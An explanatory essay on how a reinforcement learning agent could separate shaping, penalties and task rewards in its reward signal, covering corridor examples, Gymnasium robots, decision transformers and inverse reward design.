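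A designer can only shape a task this way after solving it. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) studies teachers who already know the optimal policy and its values, and who design rewards to speed up a learner. In one version, the teacher keeps changing the rewards to suit the learner's current policy. An agent that pooled its rewards over such a period would be fitting one rule to data that several rules produced. But the changes would also be evidence of how the teacher thought the agent was doing.

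### Assumptions that would settle it

An agent could use a mathematical convention to pick one account. Jenner and colleagues proved that any reward rule splits into potential-based shaping and a remainder in exactly one way if the weighted sum of the remainder's squares must be as small as possible. If all seven moves in the corridor have equal weight and γ = 1, this convention selects the two-way toll, which is wrong. It also explains the entire task reward as shaping, by giving cell 4 a potential of 1. Jenner and colleagues intended the convention for measuring how different two reward rules are, which requires only a consistent choice, but an agent trying to reconstruct the designer's code needs the split the designer used.

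The agent would do better to assume something about how people write rewards. Suppose it assumes that task rewards and penalties depend only on the cell it arrives in, and that the starting cell has a potential of 0. It can then reason along the corridor:

1. Moving left from cell 0 leaves the agent where it is and gives a reward of 0. The potential hasn't changed, so there is no charge for arriving in cell 0.
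2. The −0.1 for moving from cell 1 to cell 0 must therefore be shaping, which makes the potential of cell 1 equal to 0.1. This accounts for the whole reward for moving from cell 0 to cell 1, so arriving in cell 1 is free too.
3. The −0.1 for moving from cell 2 to cell 1 must then also be shaping, so cell 2 has a potential of 0.2. Entering cell 2 from cell 1 should have given 0.1, but it gave −0.1, so the penalty is 0.2.

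The same steps give cell 3 a potential of 0.3 and cell 4 a task reward of 1, as the designer wrote them. The first step of the argument depends on the bump against the wall. Without the bump, the agent could add a penalty for arriving in cells 0 and 2 and an equal bonus for arriving in cells 1 and 3, then adjust the potentials and the task reward to fit the same rewards.

A preference for simple rules would also favor the entry penalty, which applies to two of the seven moves and goes with evenly spaced potentials, while the toll applies to four moves and needs uneven ones. But simplicity is only a guide, and a real designer might have a good reason for a toll. A second version of the task would give better evidence. If the designer removed the charge on cell 2 and left everything else alone, the agent could subtract the old rewards from the new ones. A change of 0.2 on moves into cell 2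 would mean an entry penalty, and a change of 0.1 on moves into and out of it would mean a toll.

### Estimating the weights in a robot's reward

The corridor has so few moves that an agent can list the reward for each one. In a simulated robot, the states and actions vary continuously, so the agent will hardly ever repeat a move exactly and has to fit a formula to the rewards it sees.

The documentation for Gymnasium, an open-source collection of reinforcement learning environments, gives the formula for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah:

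r = w_f v − w_c ‖a‖²

Here v is the robot's forward velocity and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the six motor commands that make up the action. The default weights are 1 for velocity (w_f) and 0.1 for the control cost (w_c), which discourages large motor commands.

Suppose an agent moves at 2 metres per second on two steps. The squared action size is 1.5 on the first step and the reward is 1.85. On the second, the squared action size is 3.5 and the reward is 1.65. The extra 2 units of squared action size lower the reward by 0.2, so the control-cost weight is 0.1. Adding the first step's control cost of 0.15 back to its reward gives 2, so the weight on velocity is 1. With more steps, the agent could estimate the weights by linear regression, which minimises the squared errors in the predicted rewards. The fit would be close but not perfect, because the reward uses the average velocity over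 a step, while the robot's default observation contains the velocity at a single moment.

Regression needs variety in the data. If the robot's squared action size were always half its velocity, the reward would always be 0.95 times the velocity. Weights of 1 and 0.1 fit this perfectly, but so do weights of 0.95 and 0, which would mean there is no control cost. An agent that has settled into one efficient gait may therefore learn less about its reward than a clumsy one whose movements still vary.

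The agent also has to try the right formula, because regression returns a weight for squared action size only if the agent includes that quantity as a candidate term. A neural network could learn to predict the rewards accurately without containing any single number that corresponds to the 0.1 weight.

HalfCheetah also shows how the loop test can go wrong. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the velocity reward for a step is 20 times the distance moved forward in metres. This has the same form as potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and a potential of 20 times the robot's position. If the robot runs a metre forward and a metre back, its velocity rewards cancel and only the control costs are left. An agent that relied on the loop test would conclude that the velocity reward is just guidance and that the real task is to save effort, although the documented goal is to run forward as fast as possible.

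An agent could correct this mistake at the end of the episode, but only if its input includes the final reward. If the velocity reward were potential-based shaping, a robot that had covered 50 metres would receive a reward of about −1,000 on its last step, cancelling its remaining potential. The robot receives no such penalty.

### What an early ending reveals

HalfCheetah's episodes always run to their time limit, even if the robot falls on its back. By default, an episode of Hopper, a one-legged robot in the same collection, ends early if its torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or if any of its other measurements leaves the range from −100 to 100. The documentation calls a robot within these limits "healthy". The robot receives a bonus of 1 for every healthy step, plus a reward for speed, minus a small control penalty.

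The agent can easily find the bonus by regressing the reward on velocity and squared action size, which leaves a constant of 1. But it can't easily tell whether the constant is a reward for being healthy or a reward for every step. These differ only when the robot is unhealthy, and the episode ends as soon as that happens.

An agent can learn about the limits from the states in which episodes end. If an episode continues with the torso at 0.72 metres and ends one step later at 0.69, the height limit might lie between those values. But a falling robot usually tilts as it drops, so the agent needs episodes that ended when only the height or only the tilt had changed much. With enough of these, it could narrow down both limits. It would probably never discover the range from −100 to 100, because an ordinary fall doesn't come close to either bound.

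The agent also needs to distinguish episodes that end because the robot fell from those that end because of a time limit. Gymnasium reports the two separately, but an agent like RL² receives the same flag for both. It would have to notice that some episodes end after exactly 1,000 steps, whatever the robot is doing.

Hopper has no explicit penalty for falling, and the last reward before the episode ends may even be positive. But a robot that falls at step 400 loses the 600 bonuses it could still have earned, so the ending acts like a penalty of at least several hundred. An agent that looked only for negative rewards would miss the most important thing its designer discourages. To detect this penalty, the agent has to use the constant bonus and the termination rule to work out what it would have received by staying upright.

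### Moves the agent has not tried

All these methods work only for moves in the agent's data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can't work out the rewards in a state from an agent's behaviour if the agent can't reach that state. An agent reading its own rewards has the same gap, and usually a larger one, because it also lacks the rewards for moves it could have made but didn't.

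Earning reward therefore conflicts with learning about it. The corridor's agent has to step back from cell 3 to cell 2 to find out the penalty for doing so, and it loses 0.3, although it gets 0.1 back when it returns. This might be worthwhile for an agent like RL² if the knowledge could help it in later episodes, but in the corridor it wouldn't help, because the best route never goes back. The better an agent already is, the less reason it has to visit the places where its designer put penalties.

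A decision-pretrained transformer used offline has even less control over its data. If that data comes from experts, it may include very few mistakes and therefore very few penalties.

Agents can fill some gaps by generalising. An agent that has fitted HalfCheetah's reward formula at speeds of up to 3 metres per second could predict the reward at 6 metres per second. The prediction would be right under the default rule but wrong if the designer had capped the reward at 5, and the agent couldn't tell from its data which rule applied.

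### Watching behaviour and reading rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related problem, an observer watches what an agent does and tries to infer its reward rule. Research on this problem shows how much an agent gains by reading the rewards directly.

Cao and colleagues consider an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, in addition to its ordinary reward. Its best policy π then gives every action some probability, which makes its behaviour more informative than that of an agent that always picks the best action. They allow the observer to know this policy perfectly, along with the environment's dynamics, γ, and the strength λ of the bonus. Even so, the observer can choose any function v of the states and find a reward rule that fits:

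f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states the action might lead to. The last two terms are potential-based shaping with the sign reversed, so behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state. In the corridor, the agent can act in four cells and has two actions in each, so there are eight rewards. The observer gets only four independent numbers from the policy: the probability of moving right in each cell.

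Cao and colleagues found that observing a second agent can resolve most of this ambiguity. If two agents have the same reward rule but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, the observer can usually recover the rule up to a constant added to every reward. For example, an impatient agent cares less about where an action leads, so comparing it with a patient one helps to separate the immediate reward from what comes later. They note that the observer can't expect to determine the constant without directly observing at least one reward or value. An agent that reads its rewards has this information from its first step. The constant doesn't affect behaviour in their setting, because the task never ends, but it matters a great deal in Hopper, where falling ends the episode.

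Skalse and colleagues catalogue what various kinds of data leave uncertain about a reward rule, even in unlimited amounts. One ambiguity arises when actions have random results. Suppose the corridor is slippery and moving right from cell 1 works only half the time. One designer subtracts 0.2 when the agent lands in cell 2, and another subtracts 0.1 for every attempt. The average penalty is the same, so an agent would behave identically under both rules. An agent that reads each reward and sees where it landed can tell the rules apart after one attempt. The difference matters if somebody later dries the floor, because the average penalties would then differ. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the environment's dynamics change, this ambiguity can leave an inferred reward rule with essentially no guarantees.

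The table compares an observer of behaviour with an agent that reads the reward for each step. An agent that reads only total rewards can work out less than the last column suggests.

| Source of uncertainty | Watching an optimal policy | Watching a Boltzmann-rational policy | Reading each reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potential-based shaping in the rule | Remains | Remains | Removed |
| The overall scale of the rewards | Remains | Removed, if the observer knows how random the policy is | Removed |
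| How rewards depend on the result of a chancy action | Remains | Remains | Removed, if the agent sees the result |
| Rewards for moves missing from the data | Mostly remains | Remains, but only for moves that are out of reach | Remains |
| How the rule divides into parts | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The ambiguity in the last row is the one Cao and colleagues' theorem describes. Their observer can't determine the corridor's eight rewards because one number per cell is free. An agent that has tried every move knows all eight, but it can't work out how much of each the designer added as shaping, because any choice of potentials for the four cells fits the rewards.

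## How much of a shaping term survives in a target return?

A return-conditioned model, such as the decision transformer, reads returns-to-go instead of separate rewards. Adding up the rewards cancels most of any potential-based shaping, so a single return-to-go contains very little of it, but two consecutive returns-to-go together contain as much of it as an ordinary reward does.

### What cancels in the sum

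Shaping lowers a return-to-go in the same way as it lowers a Q-value. With γ = 1, the potentials along any path cancel, whether the walk is clumsy or direct. From step t to the last step T, only −Φ(s_t) is left, where s_t is the state in which the agent takes step t, so

R̂′_t = R̂_t − Φ(s_t),

where R̂_t is the return-to-go without shaping and R̂′_t is the return-to-go with it. The straight walk down the corridor gives these values:

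| Cell | Return-to-go without shaping | Potential | Return-to-go with shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If every episode starts in the same cell, shaping shifts every total by the same constant, which the potentials of the other cells don't affect. In the corridor this constant is 0, so the straight walk would total 0.8 even if the designer had given cell 3 a potential of 50.

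The cancellation is incomplete if the shaping and the return use different discounts. The decision transformer's returns have no discount, but its training data may come from an agent whose designer chose shaping with γ below 1. The shaping then contributes

−Φ(s_t) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s_{t+1}) + … + Φ(s_T)]

to the return-to-go. With γ = 0.9, the straight walk loses 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.06, which brings its total down to 0.74. An agent that steps back from cell 1 to cell 0 on the way visits cell 1 twice and ends with 0.73. That detour would cost nothing without the shaping. When the potentials are positive, mismatched shaping therefore acts like a small charge for time, and the charge is higher in more promising states. The total now contains some evidence of the potentials along the route, but only as one weighted sum.

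### What neighbouring returns give back

Two successive returns-to-go differ by exactly the reward between them:

R̂′_t − R̂′_{t+1} = r′_t,

where r′_t is the shaped reward. In the corridor, the model reads 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, and subtraction gives 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. These are the rewards for the first three steps, with the shaping still in them. A model with K steps in its context can recover K − 1 rewards this way. It can then look for shaping by comparing loops and routes, and it can't tell an entry penalty from a two-way toll any better than an agent that reads each reward directly. If the returns are discounted, it also needs to know γ, because the reward is then R̂′_t − γR̂′_{t+1}.

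A model may gain little from doing this subtraction. Its input already contains the state, so shaping only relabels the returns. For example, a return-to-go of 1 in cell 3 becomes 0.7. An ideal model trained on the shaped data would choose the same actions as one trained on the unshaped data, as long as the operator lowers the first target by Φ(s_0). Working out Φ wouldn't help it, and people watching it couldn't work out Φ either. One set of labels might still be easier for a real network to learn from than the other.

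Chen and colleagues, who introduced the decision transformer, came close to testing this in an experiment. They took data from the one-legged robot Hopper, removed every reward before the end of the episode, and gave the total on the last step. This is the same as adding potential-based shaping with a history-dependent potential equal to minus the reward collected so far. Every return-to-go in an episode is then identical, so subtracting each from the next gives 0.

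On three datasets, the decision transformer's scores fell from 107.6, 67.6 and 82.7 to 107.3, 60.7 and 78.5. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards step by step, fell from 111.0, 58.0 and 48.6 to 9.0, 5.2 and 2.0. So, at least on this robot, the decision transformer did almost as well when subtraction gave it no information.

When Chen and colleagues cut the context to a single step, which makes subtraction impossible, the score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 in the Atari game Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout. The model could have done worse because it could no longer subtract, but the cut also removed the earlier states and actions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer context helps the model identify which policy produced the actions, which wouldn't require any knowledge of single rewards.

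### Penalties stay in the total

No later step cancels a penalty. The 0.2 penalty for entering cell 2 lowers the return-to-go in cells 0 and 1, and drops out only once the agent has entered cell 2. The penalty reduces the total to 0.8, but nobody could tell from that total alone that there was a penalty, because a task reward of 0.8 without one would give the same number.

A set of episodes is more informative. Agents that enter cell 2 once, twice and three times before they finish earn 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The gaps of 0.2 suggest that some repeated event subtracts 0.2 each time, and the states in the input show that the total falls as visits to cell 2 increase.

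A termination rule also affects the total. A Hopper robot that is about to fall will miss its remaining bonuses, so its return-to-go is only a few points. In recorded data, this low number appears in the input before the fall.

### Records and requests

That foresight is possible only in training. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) note in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* that the target return during training is the total that the recorded episode earned. In training, the return-to-go in cell 3 is 0.7 because the last step's reward was 0.7. In deployment, the model reads 0.7 in cell 3 because an operator asked for 0.8 and the agent has earned 0.1 so far. If the designer had since raised the task reward to 5, the model would still read 0.7.

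The first number in a deployed model's input is therefore set by the operator, who may not be the person who wrote the reward rule. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice, which is to ask for the highest return in the training data. This reveals little about what the operator wants beyond the best possible performance. Tanaka and colleagues suggest other uses. A game developer might ask for a low return to give beginners an easier opponent, and an animator whose model is rewarded for forward speed might do the same to get a walk instead of a run. A model that could interpret these requests would learn that the operator doesn't want the highest score, which it could never learn from the reward rule.

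Requests can go wrong when the operator doesn't know what the total includes. Suppose someone asks for a return of 0.6 in the corridor, hoping for a slower walker. The reward rule has no time penalty, so the only way to finish with exactly 0.6 is to enter cell 2 twice. If cell 2 has a penalty because its floor is wet, a model that obeys the request will cross the wet floor an extra time.

### Separate channels for rewards and costs

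Some designers avoid this problem by keeping penalties out of the total. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives its model two running targets, the usual return-to-go and a cost-to-go, which is the sum of the costs from the present step to the end. A cost marks the violation of a safety rule. An operator who enters 80 and 10 wants a total reward of 80 with a total cost of no more than 10. After each step, the software subtracts the latest reward from the first target and the latest cost from the second.

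In the corridor, entering cell 2 could have a cost of 1, and the operator could ask for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The input format would then include the designer's division between task and penalty, which an agent can't recover from summed rewards. Shaping in the reward channel would still cancel.

Two channels show the model how many times the operator allows it to enter cell 2, but not how much lost reward would be as bad as one entry. The model could have learned this from a single total, where an entry is as bad as losing 0.2 of reward.

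A channel can also combine several rules. In Liu and colleagues' running tasks, a robot incurs a cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit, and the data record only whether a violation occurred. A model needs the robot's position and speed to tell which rule the robot broke. *CORMA* (2026) is a more recent design for tasks with several constraints.

Giving a model a separate cost target doesn't guarantee that its costs will stay within that target. Liu and colleagues first added the target to an ordinary decision transformer, and its costs averaged 4.42 times the limit over five simulated robot tasks. Their finished model's costs averaged 0.72 times the limit, and its reward was only slightly lower, at 83.0 compared with 86.4 on a scale where 100 is the best return in the data.

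The two main changes were to sample the model's actions from a probability distribution and to add training episodes that show what to do when the two targets conflict. Suppose the targets are a reward of 90 and a cost of 10, but no recorded episode within that cost limit earned more than 80. The software copies the best episode that kept to the limit and relabels it as if it had met both targets. The average cost rose to 1.54 times the limit without these copies and to 4.55 times the limit without the sampling.

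The relabelled returns are false as totals, because no agent earned 90. But the software adds the same constant to every return-to-go in the copy, so the differences between successive values are still the real rewards. The model also learns from the copies to put the cost limit ahead of the reward target. Its weights therefore encode the designers' priority, which the two numbers in its input do not indicate.

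When Liu and colleagues varied the cost target and kept the reward target fixed, the actual cost rose and fell with the cost target and stayed below it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts this flexibility as a main advantage of the approach, because one model can serve operators with different limits without retraining. *A Provable Approach*, however, warns that actual returns don't necessarily match their targets.

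*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that LinkedIn uses to decide whether to send a user a notification. Its rewards include predictions of whether the user will click, actual visits to the site, and a penalty for sending too many notifications. The designers keep these as a vector instead of adding them up with fixed weights, partly so that they can adjust each one later. The model receives past reward vectors in its history, so it can read that penalty directly.

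Ocejo and colleagues couldn't update the targets by subtraction, because some rewards, such as clicks, arrive after the model has to make its next decision. Their model instead predicts a range of likely returns for each reward, and the operator chooses a position in that range. The 90th percentile, for example, is a return that the model predicts it will exceed only one time in ten. The return in the input is then the model's own forecast, and the operator specifies only the percentile.

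Language models can receive separate scores too. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put several rewards into a model's prompt and fine-tuned the model to produce responses that fit them. Users can then change the scores to get a different balance. For example, a user might request 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness. A single total of 1.5 would not show which of the two the user was willing to give up. Yang and colleagues report that the method needed only about 10% of the computing time of a multi-objective reinforcement learning baseline.

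### How closely models follow their targets

A target works as an instruction only if it changes what the model does. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by varying the target over a wide range and measuring the return the model earned. The target and the earned return were highly correlated on every task and matched almost perfectly on some, including Pong and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. In the Atari game Seaquest, the model sometimes earned more than the best return in the data when given a target above it.

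Later tests were less favourable. Tanaka and colleagues chose seven evenly spaced targets for each dataset, from near the bottom of its recorded returns to near the top, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. They trained each kind of model three times on simulated robots and ran 100 episodes per target each time. The decision transformer missed its target by an average of 19.5 points across 12 datasets. A model that ignored its target and always scored 50 would miss by 28.6, so the targets had some influence, but not much. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the decision transformer missed by 36.9, worse than always scoring 50.

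Tanaka and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each item in a transformer's input contributes to the next computation. The attention weights must add up to 1, and in a decision transformer trained on a four-legged robot, most of the weight went to states and very little to returns-to-go. The robot passed its target return and kept collecting reward at almost the same rate, although its return-to-go had fallen far below zero.

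The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) processes the returns-to-go separately and then feeds them into every state and action, so that the network can't give all its attention to the states. This reduced the average error on the robots to 10.8, but on the HalfCheetah dataset where the error had been 36.9, it only fell to 36.3.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, changed the training instead. Their method, Q-Align DT, uses a second network to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. During training, the software raises or lowers the target slightly and checks how the model's action changes. A loss term penalizes the model if a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimate, or a lower target to one with a higher estimate.

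| | Tanaka and colleagues | Yang and Zhang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Seven per dataset, within the recorded returns | Every 100 points across the benchmark's range of returns |
| Datasets | 12, from four robots | 9, from three robots |
| Error measure | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
| Decision transformer | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| RADT | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Q-Align DT | Not tested | 9.0 |

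The columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column. The two studies also disagree on particular cases. On one HalfCheetah dataset of an agent's early training experience, Tanaka and colleagues found errors of 7.2 for the decision transformer and 1.8 for RADT. Yang and Zhang found 30.9 and 50.2 on the same dataset, and report that the models they tested hardly responded to the target in HalfCheetah. The range of targets probably explains much of the gap. Tanaka and colleagues asked only for returns similar to those in the data, while Yang and Zhang also asked for returns that the data may not contain. The range of targets could also explain why Chen and colleagues saw such a close match on HalfCheetah in 2021.

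Training a model to score highly can make it worse at matching a target return. Yang and Zhang also tested two methods that push the model towards actions with high estimated value, whatever the target is. Both scored well when the target was high, but their average errors were 34.2 and 32.8, compared with 21.4 for the plain decision transformer.

HalfCheetah's reward combines a reward for speed with a penalty for effort, and Q-Align DT was trained only on their sum. Even so, it ran faster when Yang and Zhang raised the target return and more cautiously when they lowered it. They then used the same model, without retraining, on a task where the robot has to run at a given speed, and controlled it only through the target return. Its average return was −142, compared with −765 for the decision transformer (closer to 0 is better). So the model had learned that higher returns go with faster running.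 It could have learned this without separating the reward for speed from the penalty for effort, since the two usually rise together.

### When a high return was luck

Better training can't fully solve the problem if results depend on chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) explains why with a three-action game. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average, but one pays 1 half the time and loses an average of 6 the other half. The training data come from a player who chooses at random.

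Now suppose an operator asks for a return of 1. Two thirds of the recorded episodes that earned 1 came from the safe action, and a third came from the gamble. A model that copies those episodes will gamble a third of the time, and its average return will be

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17.

More data won't help, because the episodes that earned 1 never include the gamble's losses. In training, a return-to-go of 1 next to the gamble means that the player is about to win, but in deployment it is only the return the operator wants.

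Paster and colleagues proved that a model of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that an episode met the goal adds no information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. Returns usually don't meet this condition in games of chance. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the return-conditioned model won about 57% of the time at best, and it did no better with 5 million frames of data than with 250,000.

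Potential-based shaping doesn't add to this problem, because it cancels along every path, lucky or not, but penalties can. If the corridor's floor is wet on only half the days and the penalty applies only then, the same straight walk earns 1 on dry days and 0.8 on wet ones. In the training data, a return-to-go of 1 in cell 0 would indicate that the floor ahead is dry. An operator who asks for 1 on a wet day gives the model that same signal even though the floor is wet.

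Paster and colleagues' solution, ESPER, groups episodes that reflect similar behaviour, regardless of luck, and replaces each episode's return with its group's average. The safe action is then labelled 1 and the gamble −2.5, so a request for 1 leads to the safe action every time. ESPER won 81% of its games of 2048. But because its labels are averages, two successive labels no longer differ by exactly the reward the agent received where luck plays a part. A model trained on these labels follows its targets more reliably, but it can't recover each reward, or the shaping inside it, as precisely by subtracting successive labels.

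## When is a reward evidence about what its designer wanted?

Even if an agent knows the reward rule and has correctly guessed how it splits into parts, it knows only what its designer wrote. To infer what the designer wanted, it also needs an assumption about how people choose rewards. Different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

### The written reward as an observation

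*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed one such assumption. In its main example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that must reach a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Then the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought about. If it takes her reward as the definition of its task, it may drive straight in. The paper proposes that the robot instead treat the reward as an observation about what Alice wants, and take into account that she wrote it with lawns and dirt paths in mind.

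They call the reward Alice wrote the proxy, and the one she would really like the robot to maximise the true reward. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well on the true reward:

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β E[r*(ξ)]),

where r̃ is the proxy, r* is the true reward, and r*(ξ) is the true reward for a path ξ. E averages over the paths a robot would take in the training environment if it followed the proxy. The number β is how competent the robot assumes Alice to be. Suppose one proxy leads to behaviour worth 3 to her and another to behaviour worth 2. With β = 1 she is about 2.7 times as likely to write the better one, and with β = 5 about 148 times. With β = 0 she picks at random, and her choice is evidence of nothing.

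The robot knows the proxy and has to infer the true reward, so it applies Bayes' rule. It gives each candidate true reward a prior probability, multiplies this by the likelihood of Alice's proxy under that candidate, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It must also rescale the likelihoods so that, for each candidate, the probabilities of all the proxies Alice could have written add up to 1. This stops the robot from favouring candidates just because they give every path a high score.

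The rescaling takes a lot of computation because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every alternative proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, the robot considers only a sample of the alternatives. In the second, it finds the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, treats it as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning to those demonstrations.

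"Inverse Reward Design" compares its method to the way people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" usually implies that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. To interpret a reward in this way, an agent needs to know what else the designer could have written and where she expected the reward to be used. Agents that read their own rewards usually know neither. They receive values one at a time, so they first have to infer the rule that produced them, and the usual numerical formats don't describe the rules the designer rejected.

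### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were about 5% lava. They compared how often a robot using the method entered lava with how often a robot that maximised the proxy did.

In the easiest test, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. On a map without lava, the weight on that feature makes no difference to behaviour, so every weight fits Alice's choice equally well. The robot therefore treated her view of lava as unknown. In another test, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. Alice's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have fitted her choice just as well. The robot headed for the target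 that both sensors classified as the target.

The harder tests had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, and their distribution depended on the terrain. In one version, the proxy was a linear formula fitted to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, and the robot still mostly avoided lava. In the other, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy used the label. Every method did worse in this version, because the classifier had no category for lava and was quite likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

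The robots in Lavaland avoided lava because they planned for the worst of a sample of plausible true rewards. Uncertainty alone would not have kept them out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short cut through lava saves 2 points, and that the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose 10 points by crossing lava and a 90% chance that it would lose none. The expected loss is 1 point, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would take the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for the worst would also keep a robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

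### Same behaviour, same evidence

The likelihood formula depends on the proxy only through the behaviour it produces. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) treats this as an advantage, because a designer can answer questions about simple rewards while the agent infers a complicated one. But this dependence also means the method can't learn anything from potential-based shaping.

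Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot chooses paths with probabilities proportional to exp(total reward). In the corridor, shaping doesn't change these probabilities, so the designer's rule has the same likelihood with or without shaping, whatever the true reward is, and the agent would draw the same conclusions in both cases.

Even an agent that knows the penalty on cell 2 is exactly 0.2 could also conclude almost nothing about why it is there, because the penalty doesn't change the best route. A robot that makes mistakes sometimes turns back, and the penalty makes this rarer. That would be slight evidence that the designer dislikes either visits to cell 2 or wasted time.

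This result is strange because most people would expect a penalty on one particular cell to be the most revealing thing in the corridor. It follows from the assumption that designers choose rewards only for their effect on the finished robot's behaviour in training. A designer who adds something with no such effect must have had another reason.

For shaping, the usual reason is to speed up learning. An agent could allow for this by assuming that the designer cares about the whole training run, for example with

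P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β E[r*(ξ₁) + … + r*(ξ_N)]),

where ξ₁ to ξ_N are the paths the learner takes in N training episodes, including the clumsy early ones. This designer has a reason to add potentials that rise towards cell 4, because they get the learner to the end sooner. The potentials are then evidence that she expected the learner to need help and of where she thought it should go. The average E has to use her beliefs about the corridor, which may be wrong. If she thought the exit was on the left, she might write potentials that rise to the left, although she wants exactly the same thing as before.

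Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention earlier research which found that the best reward for a limited agent may differ from the true one. They study the opposite case, in which the designer is limited and her proxy differs from the true reward by mistake. An agent that reads a reward needs to know which case it is in, because it should try to work out what the designer forgot if the difference is a mistake, whereas a deliberate difference may matter only during training. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly suggests that practitioners usually treat rewards as measures of how good states and actions are, and that shaping is the most prominent exception.

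An agent can learn more if it sees several versions of a reward. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of a program that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a penalty of 1 per dollar, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty of 5 per stop, it picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she thinks the reward is finished. Her final reward has no penalty for overnight flights, because the program never wrongly chose one while she was watching.

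Mindermann and colleagues solve this by asking Alice to compare rewards that she would never have written. One might lead the agent to book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight, so her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight. If Alice only names the best of five candidate rewards, she can give five possible answers, but a series of comparisons lets her give any of 120 rankings. In simulations, after as few as five questions about small sets of randomly chosen rewards, agents made better decisions in new environments than they did with ordinary inverse reward design. However, the simulated designers answered according to the same formula that the agent used to interpret them, and real people may not.

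### Three explanations for one penalty

A penalty that appears between one version of a reward and the next might be a repair, but most agents see only one version. Suppose an agent in the corridor has worked out that entering cell 2 costs 0.2, and it considers three explanations:

- Something fragile is in cell 2, such as a glass sculpture.
- Earlier agents loitered there, because an older version of the reward paid them for every visit, and the designer added the penalty to move them on.
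- An automatic search set the penalty, after trying thousands of combinations of numbers and keeping the one that trained agents fastest.

The numbers in this table are invented. The likelihood is the probability that a designer or a search would produce this penalty if the explanation were true.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
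| Something fragile | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Loitering agents | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Automatic search | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.17, and dividing each by 0.17 gives the posterior. The search goes from the most probable explanation before the update to the least probable after it, because a search would be more likely to put penalties like 0.1837 on several cells than a round 0.2 on one.

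The result depends heavily on the priors. If the agent had started with priors of 0.9 for the search, 0.04 for something fragile and 0.06 for loitering, the posteriors would be 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24. The likelihoods reflect general knowledge about people, for example that they protect fragile things, patch their mistakes and like round numbers. The agent can't get this knowledge from the rewards in the corridor.

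The explanation for the penalty makes no difference in the corridor, because the agent has to pass through cell 2 anyway. But suppose the agent moves to a new building where two equally short routes lead to the exit, one of them passes a glass sculpture, and the new reward has no penalties. If the old penalty was meant to protect something fragile, the designer would probably prefer the route that avoids the sculpture. If it was meant to stop loitering, or came from a search, either route is fine.

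An agent with no concept of a designer can't form the first two explanations, because it can't represent the idea that somebody wants the sculpture to stay intact. It might notice the sculpture, and it could certainly learn that entering cell 2 reduces its reward by 0.2, but it would treat that penalty as a fact about its world, like a steep hill.

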